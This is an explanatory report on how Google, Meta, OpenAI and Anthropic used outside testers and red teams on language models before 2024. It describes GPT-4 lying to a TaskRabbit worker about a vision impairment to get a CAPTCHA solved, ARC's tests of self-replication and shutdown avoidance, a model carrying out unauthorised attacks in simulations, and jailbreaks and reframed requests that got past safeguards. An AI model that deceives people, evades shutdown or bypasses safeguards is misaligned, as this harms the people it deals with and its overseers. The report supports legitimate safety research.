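# External testing of AI models at Google and Meta before 2024, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

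## What counts as external testing of an AI model

External testing of an AI model is testing by people who do not work for the company that developed it. Most of the debate about such testing concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions or hold a conversation. Before releasing one, a company usually wants to know how it will respond to careless or malicious users, for example whether it will give dangerous medical advice or help someone make a poison.

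Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that nothing substitutes for a company's own evaluation of its model, because its employees know the model's design and have more access to it than outsiders do. But those employees also work for the company that wants to sell the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

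This report compares four American companies in the years before 2024. Google built the language models LaMDA, PaLM and Gemini and the chatbot Bard. Its AI research arm has been called Google DeepMind since April 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built the Llama models. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 and became famous for its chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, makes the Claude models.

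### From training to release

Developers build a language model in stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a standard account of them. The longest stage is pre-training. For weeks or months, the developer feeds text to the model while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The result of pre-training is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has no settled habit of refusing requests. If asked how to pick a lock, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions about locks.

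Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which converses and refuses some requests. Developers typically train the model on example replies first. People then compare its answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer alternates between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results, and saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular points in its development. The checkpoint that testers saw in spring may therefore differ a good deal from the model that the public gets in summer.

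The developer then builds a product around the model, often with a filter that blocks some prompts and answers, and releases it. Many companies keep the weights on their own machines and let people send prompts through a website or an API, an interface for other software. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights so others can download, run and modify the model. Meta did this with both the base and chat models of Llama 2. The difference matters for testing because a company can patch a hosted model when somebody finds a fault, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

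Testers can come in at any of these points, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs of each. Testers who get a model before any safety work can learn what it is capable of while there is still time to adjust the training, but such models are awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by release. Testers who get the model with its safeguards on see something closer to the product, though it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that will accompany it. Testers can examine exactly what users have only after release, when people are already using it.

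### Red teaming and structured evaluation

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output to find its weaknesses. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for exercises that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI adopted the term for AI systems. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes the order's definition as strikingly vague. The definition does not specify who besides the developer should take part or what should happen to the findings.

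A red teamer follows hunches, for example by recasting a blunt request that failed as a story or trying it in another language. A structured evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It allows a comparison between two models, or between two checkpoints of one model, which free exploration makes difficult, but it covers only what its writers thought of. Developers use the results of red teaming to build structured evaluations. When outside red teamers found gaps in the defences of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, the company had its language model GPT-4 produce many more prompts based on some of theirs. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI then used the enlarged set to check automatically that the system refused such requests or rewrote them safely.

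A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, for instance through weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. It can take either form. Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued for such tests in May 2023. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and they listed nine capabilities to check, including deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. These tests need separate treatment because ordinary safety tests can miss dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that is always polite may still be good at breaking into computers.

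With all of these methods, a bad result is stronger evidence that a system can behave badly than a clean result is that it can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may be capable of worse behaviour than any the testers find.

### Five questions about any test

That outsiders tested a model is not very informative by itself. Much depends on the answers to five questions, which overlap heavily with the headings under which Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises:

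1. Who tests the model?
2. What access do they have?
3. When do they test, relative to release?
4. Which harms do they look for?
5. What can their findings change?

Outside testers usually get black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read answers but not see the model's weights or training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and from white-box access, which gives the full view and lets testers train the model further. Black-box access itself varies. Testers can find out what the model is able to do if they have a version that never refuses, but if it refuses every request, they learn mostly about its refusals.

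Timing covers both when testers start and how long they get. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. Some testing periods were still short in 2025, when the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The harms that testers look for depend partly on who the testers are. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers (people paid to write prompts or rate answers, usually through an online platform) worked under time limits and tended to focus on harms that were easy to produce. More difficult attacks could go untried. Hand-picked experts had fewer limits on their time, chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

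A finding may lead the developer to retrain the model, add a filter, restrict or delay the release, or do nothing. In 2022, red teamers working on DALL-E 2 found that "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden ones, got sexual images past the system's defences, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment. Incomplete testing can also delay a release, as when Meta held back one size of Llama 2 because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Testing that starts a few days before a fixed launch date will rarely lead the developer to retrain the model.

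### Six kinds of tester

If an external tester is any person or organisation outside the developer's staff, an employee from another department does not qualify, however separate that department is from the model team. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a safety unit that is separate from the model's builders and reports directly to the company's leaders. That unit would also be internal, though it may have better access than any outsider and more power to stop a release.

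Contractors from a vendor, a firm that supplies workers or testing services, are literally external because they are not on the developer's payroll. Otherwise their position is close to that of staff, since the developer normally chooses which harms to test for, writes the instructions and keeps the results. Vendors of this kind took part in the red teaming of Llama 2. Crowdworkers are in the same position, except that they typically see the model for one short task at a time and need no special knowledge of the harm they are testing for.

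Invited early users, whom Google calls trusted testers, try something close to the finished product and send feedback. Google used them for Bard. This is a sensible way to catch wrong answers and confusing behaviour, but it is red teaming only if the users set out to attack the product, and few users could tell whether instructions for making a toxin would work.

Testing by paid domain experts could count as external testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried biological scenarios of their own on a version of the model without refusals, then scored how far its guidance would help a novice. The public reads OpenAI's own summary of the exercise in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's properties and risks.

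Testing by an outside organisation that writes its own report is probably closest to what most people mean by "external testing". The non-profit METR and Apollo Research have both published reports on OpenAI models. OpenAI's assessors still sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as evaluation in which the testers use their own judgement about methods and conclusions and communicate the findings without undue influence from the developer. It adds that the testers must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Whether a right of approval amounts to undue influence depends on how the company uses it, which outsiders can seldom see.

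Whether testers are paid is not a reliable guide to their independence. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it, and says that no payment depends on the result. An unpaid early user with no instructions or expertise may have no financial tie to the developer but also find nothing important.

### How one phrase covers different tests

Suppose a fictional company, Halden, launches a chatbot in September and announces that it was "externally tested before release". The announcement would be true in each of the four invented histories that follow.

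"External testing" could describe any of four cases at Halden, a hypothetical AI developer. In the first, forty contractors from a vendor spent April writing hostile prompts from a list that Halden gave them. Halden trained the model on the failures and launched a later checkpoint that no outsider had seen. In the second, a thousand customers used the finished app for two weeks in August and complained that it was slow and bad at train times, but none of them asked it about poisons. In the third, Halden paid a toxicologist to test a version that did not refuse requests for four days, learned that the model could correct mistakes in a dangerous recipe, and added a filter. The toxicologist signed a confidentiality agreement and cannot discuss the work. In the fourth, a non-profit had black-box access for five days and published an eleven-page report under its own name, which described its methods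 and concluded that it could not rule out that the model would seriously help a poisoner.

Someone who worries about poisons would care about the last two histories and could examine only the last. The announcement does not distinguish them.

Published documents often give little information about the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (a thorough account). The average was 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for their selection and pay. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and Google DeepMind typically does not name the ones it uses. When an evaluator is unnamed, outsiders cannot check how strong the test was, though the missing name does not show that it was weak.

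There is still no agreed standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, found little consensus on the protocols for external assessments, on their scope or on the disclosure of results. Developers largely control the terms, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, since outside evaluation typically happens when they opt in or pay for it. That is beginning to shift. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and an Illinois law will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. In 2022 and 2023 the four companies had no such rules to follow, and each decided for itself whom to invite before these releases:

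- **January 2022:** Google publishes its paper on LaMDA, which it had first shown in May 2021.
- **April 2022:** Google publishes its paper on PaLM.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases the first Claude.
- **21 March 2023:** Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain.
- **11 July 2023:** Anthropic releases Claude 2.
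- **18 July 2023:** Meta releases the weights of Llama 2.
- **6 December 2023:** Google announces Gemini in three sizes and puts the middle one, Gemini Pro, into Bard.
- **8 February 2024:** Google releases the largest, Gemini Ultra, to paying subscribers.

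## How OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers in 2022 and 2023

### DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT

OpenAI dates its external red teaming from DALL-E 2, the image generator it released in April 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company had earlier made preliminary risk assessments of the text generator GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. But scholars were still probing GPT-3 for bias while vetted companies were using it commercially. In an interview quoted in Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team said that the company had allowed both at the same time, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

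In February 2022, before releasing DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the system. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and the company did so. At first only about 400 people could use DALL-E 2, including employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, and none could use it commercially. The "visual synonyms" that red teamers found also led OpenAI to strengthen its defences. Outsiders therefore affected both the system and the terms of its release, though it is hard to tell how much persuading OpenAI needed on the terms, since it had also started GPT-3 with a limited group.

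Vox credited OpenAI for the change but questioned the launch. The company already knew that DALL-E 2 produced stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants, and it had no good fix. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data to protect women from one kind of harm, the system produced fewer images of women overall.

Much less is known about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Ahmad and colleagues list the launches for which OpenAI has published red teaming details. These are DALL-E 2, GPT-4, GPT-4's image-reading version, DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1, but not ChatGPT. They write that OpenAI has used external red teaming for "frontier AI model deployments" since DALL-E 2. It is unclear whether that includes ChatGPT, because it ran on a model from the existing GPT-3.5 family. Outsiders may have tested it before launch, but there is no public account of who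 they were or what they found.

OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4 to make things up less often. In August 2022, it had also begun recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. This was OpenAI's most elaborate outside testing, and it was already under way when ChatGPT came out, months before GPT-4's public release in March 2023.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

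GPT-4 is probably the best-documented case of outside testing before 2024. The main source is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and started recruiting testers the same month, so the earliest testers could have had about seven months to test it.

More than 50 experts took part. OpenAI approached researchers and professionals in fairness, AI alignment, online trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It chose these fields partly because earlier models had caused problems in them and partly because users were increasingly interested in them. It chose the people for their research or experience.

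OpenAI acknowledged that this method had biases. The testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced how they probed the model's politics and values. The company also thought its recruiting favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Such a group is well placed to judge a chemical synthesis but could easily overlook a problem that mainly affects Swahili speakers.

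OpenAI thanked 41 of the testers by name and added that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans for the model. Readers can use the names to look up what these people know about the subjects they tested. The card mentions that OpenAI contracted the cybersecurity experts, but gives no general account of testers' pay or of what they were free to publish.

The experts tested several versions of GPT-4. These included GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but given few safeguards, and earlier versions of the launch model with some of its safeguards in place. OpenAI had found the base model too awkward for experts to use effectively. The company worked in rounds. It guessed which areas were riskiest, had people test them, added safeguards and tested again. Its own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

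### What the experts found and what OpenAI changed

Some of the testers examined whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and suggest companies that might supply equipment. But many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have delayed a weapon-maker, especially when the testers asked for multi-step instructions. The testers also could not get the model to design new biochemical substances.

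Comparing the model with search engines is a better test than asking whether it will discuss weapons, because the comparison measures what the model adds to information that is already available. The exercise was still small and exploratory. OpenAI did not give the number of questions or testers, and noted that the red team had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

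A chemistry tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a supplier sold a compound. Given a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The same method could in principle find substitutes for a dangerous chemical. The tester then tried to buy one of the compounds. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, for reasons OpenAI could not establish.

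The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in a program if the code was short enough, but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It wrote realistic phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) when given background information about the target. Other testers thought it could rival human propagandists in many areas, particularly if a person edited its output.

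OpenAI added prompts written by red teamers to GPT-4's refusal training data. It used the experts' observations to decide which automatic tests to build and to judge which safeguards worked best. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an expert who asked about making a dangerous chemical at home. The expert presented the request as a new procedure, written in everyday language, and asked the model to supply the details. An early version of GPT-4 gave the steps. OpenAI then collected more training data on such requests, and the version it launched on 14 March refused.

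Sometimes a finding led to more research instead of a refusal. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and numbers. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read.

By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content, and it produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The outside experts' work accounts for only part of these improvements, because the training also drew on prompts from ordinary users, from other datasets and from models. The safeguards were still easy to get around. OpenAI published examples of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass them, that still worked on the launch version. In one, a user claimed an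 academic purpose and told the model to adopt an extremist's views.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in prediction competitions, to estimate how launching GPT-4 might speed up a race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would reduce this effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and released the model in March. It had not asked the forecasters whether to delay, and it may have had good reasons to go ahead. Outsiders could change what GPT-4 refused to do, but there is no sign that they changed its release date.

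### ARC's test of autonomous replication

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose founder had worked at OpenAI, for a narrower test. ARC tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, that is, acquire money and computing power and set up copies of itself without human help. A model that could do this might be very difficult to shut down. ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

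GPT-4 on its own only produces text, so ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, running on a rented server with a small amount of money and access to a language model, could earn more money, copy itself and become more robust.

ARC also tested individual steps, including running a phishing attack against a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding traces of activity and hiring people online for small jobs. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal that it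 was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could invent a useful lie to get a task done. It is much weaker evidence that the model could run a long operation by itself, and ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

ARC did not have the version that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, two areas where weaknesses had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement about the launched GPT-4, but it released the model without waiting for this.

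The risk was probably small. The earlier versions had failed, and OpenAI kept the weights on its own machines, so it could have restricted the model if later tests had gone badly. But the finding applies directly only to the versions ARC tested, and applying it to the released model means relying on OpenAI's view of how much had changed.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's largest exercise with outside testers in this period was a research study conducted before the company had a public product. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports on 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork.

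Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". Workers got a short list of example topics but could choose their own. After each message the assistant offered two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A task consisted of five conversations and paid $7.50 to $9.50 on Mechanical Turk.

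The workers did not know which model they were attacking. There were twelve, in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, another word for weights) and four types:

- **Plain:** a language model that had seen one example conversation and had no particular safeguards.
- **Prompted:** the same model with 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Rejection sampling:** a prompted model that wrote 16 answers, of which a second model selected the two least harmful.
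- **Reinforcement learning:** a prompted model that Anthropic had trained further to get high scores from that second model.

The main result was that models with reinforcement learning became significantly harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference for the other three types. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers. The example conversations did not help significantly, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier results from fixed sets of questions. This is a good argument for letting people attack a model freely, since the fixed questions had made a weak safeguard look effective.

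Anthropic measured harm with a scoring model trained on the workers' choices between pairs of answers. It used the model's scores both to build the two most heavily protected types and to compare all four, which could make those two look less harmful than they were. The workers' own ratings of their success avoid that problem, but they depend on what each worker considered harmful, and Anthropic deliberately left that word undefined.

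These crowdworkers count as external testers, but their independence was limited because Anthropic chose the models, wrote the instructions, analysed the results and published the conclusions. The workers supplied attacks and ratings, but could not investigate something else or write a report that disagreed with the company's.

There were also limits to what the workers could find. Ganguli and colleagues say that they did not know what expertise their workers had, whereas OpenAI had selected experts in particular areas for DALL-E 2's red team. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset reflects the habits of a fairly small group.

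The study was unusually open in other respects. Anthropic published the full set of attacks, along with its instructions, pay rates and statistical methods, so other researchers could look for patterns it had missed. OpenAI published selected examples from its work on GPT-4 and described them as cherry-picked.

### Claude and the scaling policy

ARC tested Claude as well as GPT-4. In *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), it concluded that the versions it had tried did not seem able to replicate autonomously and become hard to shut down, though they could complete many of the steps. This is better evidence that Anthropic's models were tested independently than the much larger crowdworker study, because ARC designed the test and published a conclusion under its own name.

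Companies such as Notion and Quora used the first Claude in a closed trial for some months before its release in March 2023. They were early customers, more like Google's trusted testers than a red team.

When Anthropic launched Claude 2 in July 2023, the safety result in its announcement came from an in-house test. Software ran the model through a large set of harmful prompts and scored the answers, and employees regularly checked the scores by hand. Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless answers. The announcement did not give outsiders a way to repeat the test. Anthropic did bring in outside biosecurity experts that year.

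In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. It promised not to deploy a level 3 model if testing by "world-class" red teamers showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. This went further than a promise to test, since a bad result would block the release.

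Anthropic's promise to use "world-class" testers did not specify who would employ them. The company could have kept it by using its own staff, or contractors who reported only to Anthropic. The promise applied to level 3, so it did not cover Claude 2.

### Where the two companies differed

OpenAI organised its outside testing around particular releases. It brought in relevant experts months before launching GPT-4, gave them successive versions and changed the model in response. Anthropic ran its big study to learn more generally how to do red teaming and which safeguards worked. The data went into training safer models, but none of the twelve systems that the workers attacked was about to be launched.

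The companies used different kinds of testers, which affected the harms they looked for. OpenAI's experts covered weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda as well as offensive content, and they could judge whether technical advice was correct. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly found harms that an ordinary person can recognise, from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic relied on ARC and, later in 2023, on its biosecurity experts.

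OpenAI and Anthropic were most alike in how they used ARC. Both let it examine a dangerous possibility that their own safety tests might have missed, and both let it publish its conclusions. Neither had publicly given ARC the power to stop a release. Their practice therefore gives a standard for judging Google and Meta: knowledgeable outsiders got early access and at least one could publish its own conclusions, but the company made the decisions.

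### Outside testing in 2026

Both companies now have outside organisations test their models for dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete such an attack, though the simulated network had no active defences. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported that the model had a 39% success rate on a set of hard hacking challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

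## How Google reviewed LaMDA and PaLM internally

In 2022 Google had two of the world's most capable language models, LaMDA and PaLM, but made neither generally available. Internal committees decided what the company could release, and its employees and hired crowdworkers did most of the testing.

### The AI Principles and the people who applied them

Google announced its AI Principles in 2018, after employees objected to its work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify potential drone targets. They list seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of technology that Google would not build, such as weapons. Under the aim that AI should be "built and tested for safety", Google promises tests in constrained environments "in appropriate cases", without specifying who should carry them out.

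Nextgov's *Google Created a 'Responsible Innovation Team' to Check If Its AI Is Ethical* (2018) describes the groups that applied the principles. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. The groups had made more than 100 assessments by December 2018. 9to5Google noted that Google did not publicly name their members.

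A review began when a team asked for one or when the reviewers chose a project themselves. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, the reviewers worked out which principles applied and weighed the possible benefits and harms, using earlier decisions as precedents. They could ask for technical tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and for changes to the product. They then decided whether Google should go ahead, but decisions that might affect several products went to the executives. The reviewers consulted Google's own specialists as needed and outside advisers, such as human rights experts, "if necessary".

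The review was therefore mainly a judgement about a project, and testing was one thing reviewers could request. It was also partly voluntary. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says that a team "can request" a review before launch. Google was stricter about large language models. In 2021 its executive council ruled that research on them could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch one without a full review, according to the company's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*.

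### What a refusal meant

A refusal usually covered a particular use and could change later. In 2018 the executives backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition, but they later approved a tightly restricted tool for recognising celebrities. In 2019 a committee in Google's cloud business rejected a product for judging people's creditworthiness because it might discriminate by race or gender. The committee confirmed the decision in 2020, and the business then stopped developing custom systems for the same purpose.

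Reviewers could also let researchers publish a paper without releasing the technology. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes a system that could learn to imitate a voice. The reviewers allowed the paper because they concluded that the method had limited potential for misuse, but Google did not release the code or models.

By 2022, most reviews ended in approval, provided the team made the changes reviewers suggested. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes in detail a harder case, the image generator Imagen. Google at first blocked Imagen from producing pictures of people, even in internal tests. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could identify the photorealistic ones, so Google began to allow people in images as long as no face looked like a photograph. It still did not release Imagen to the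 public, partly because small internal assessments had found that the model tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to gender stereotypes.

These cases are good evidence that the reviewers could turn down work that might have made money, but weaker evidence that they turned down the right work, because Google chose which cases to describe and outsiders could not examine the systems.

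### The outside council and the ethics researchers

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year and a public report on the discussions, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. It dissolved the council in April, the month set for the first meeting, after employees protested against James's appointment. The meetings would have given some outsiders a regular view of how Google made its decisions, though they would not have amounted to testing.

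Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which did its own research and advised on products. They were employees, not external testers, but they were willing to disagree with the company. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* gives both sides' accounts of their departures.

In November 2020 a Google vice president told Gebru to retract a paper or remove the names of its Google authors. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, surveyed the risks of large language models, including the risk that they repeat prejudices in their training text. It discussed BERT, a Google model used in the company's search engine. Gebru refused and set conditions, saying she would choose a suitable last day if Google could not meet them. On 2 December she learned that Google had accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says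 she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Google denies that it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant work, such as efforts to reduce bias in language models, and that the authors had not submitted it for internal approval in time. The authors replied that they had shown it to others at Google. Several researchers said the company enforced the deadline unevenly.

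Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of removing business-sensitive documents and other employees' private data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been sending herself emails in which she and Gebru discussed discrimination. Both women blamed a sexist and racist culture for their exclusion from meetings about AI ethics. Mitchell said that her team had been working hard to help Google make good decisions, not attacking its products.

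Outsiders can't settle who was right about the paper's quality or the terms of Gebru's departure, but on either account, managers had a say in whether employees could publish research on the risks of a technology Google was developing. The same was true of the team's study of whether self-driving cars from Waymo, another Alphabet company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well. Waymo would see the results first and decide whether the researchers could publish them. Google later said it had changed its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent.

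### Meena and the request for outside access

LaMDA began as a chatbot called Meena, which Google described in January 2020. Crowdworkers chatted with it and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific averaged 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, said the work had focused solely on those two qualities. They called safety and bias a "key focus area" and said Google was not releasing a demonstration to outside researchers because both were difficult to address. They added that Google might still share a checkpoint in the coming months.

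In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the model's makers, had pushed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, and later to let the public try it. According to the report, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, executives repeatedly turned them down and said at least once that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in late 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.

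Most of the people behind this account are unnamed, but Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, gave the same reason on the record. It also fits what Google published in 2020. Google's spokesman did not dispute that the company had held the chatbot back. He said it had been through many reviews, that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons, and that a research prototype is far from a reliable product that people can safely use every day.

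Safety may not have been the only consideration. Current and former employees told the Journal that earlier controversies had made executives wary that a public demonstration might harm Google's reputation and its search advertising business. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired in 2022 after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered releasing a version that May and dropped the idea when his claims caused a stir internally. Google has said his concerns had no merit.

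### How Google tested LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the testing in detail. The largest version of the model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The researchers first wrote rules against harmful answers (such as instructions for violent crime), unfair treatment of groups, and misinformation.

People then held about 8,000 conversations with the model, each lasting five to ten exchanges. Some conversations were ordinary, some covered sensitive topics, and some were red teaming, in which testers tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules. The paper calls these testers "expert analysts" in one place and crowdworkers in another. Its appendix says the participants were a mix of employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers, and its demographic survey counts 106 volunteers, including repeat participants, and only 20 crowdworkers.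 The model had no safety filters, so participants saw more of its raw behaviour than later users would.

A different group of crowdworkers, supplied by a vendor, labelled the answers. Three people checked each answer against the rules, and it counted as safe if at least two of them found no violation of each rule. About 86% of some 48,000 answers passed.

Google used the labels to train LaMDA to judge its own answers. The model produced several candidate replies to a message and estimated how safe each one was, and the system discarded any that fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by a score for quality, in which P is the model's estimate of the probability that a reply has the quality in question:

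score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The user saw the reply with the highest score. Google also used these judgements to select 800,000 good turns of dialogue from 2.5 million, and trained the model further on the selected turns.

This training made LaMDA's answers significantly safer, whereas making the model larger without it barely helped. When a user asked how to get rid of homeless people, the version without it suggested sending them to war, and the trained version replied that "you can always offer to help". But the training did not improve every answer. When a user said they felt depressed, the untrained version's suggestions included going to a psychiatrist, while the trained version recommended watching stand-up comedy and forgetting about it. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained version's answers were still problematic.

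To measure the improvement, Google kept 1,458 turns from the hostile conversations out of the training data and had each version of the model respond to them. The weakness of this structured evaluation was that it reused old attacks without adapting them to the new defences. Anthropic's crowdworker study found later that year that fixed questions can make a weak safeguard look effective.

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that most of their testers could find common problems but not rare ones, and that a rare error might have severe consequences. They proposed continuous testing by a larger and more diverse group, along with work with "trusted partners" to build public confidence. All the participants were in the United States. The researchers left malicious use of the model for future research and did not report a dangerous-capability evaluation.

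The testers' work affected the model directly, as it did at OpenAI. But most of the testers were employees, and the crowdworkers were no more independent than Anthropic's. Google told participants that it would not release the data, whereas Anthropic published its testers' attacks.

### AI Test Kitchen

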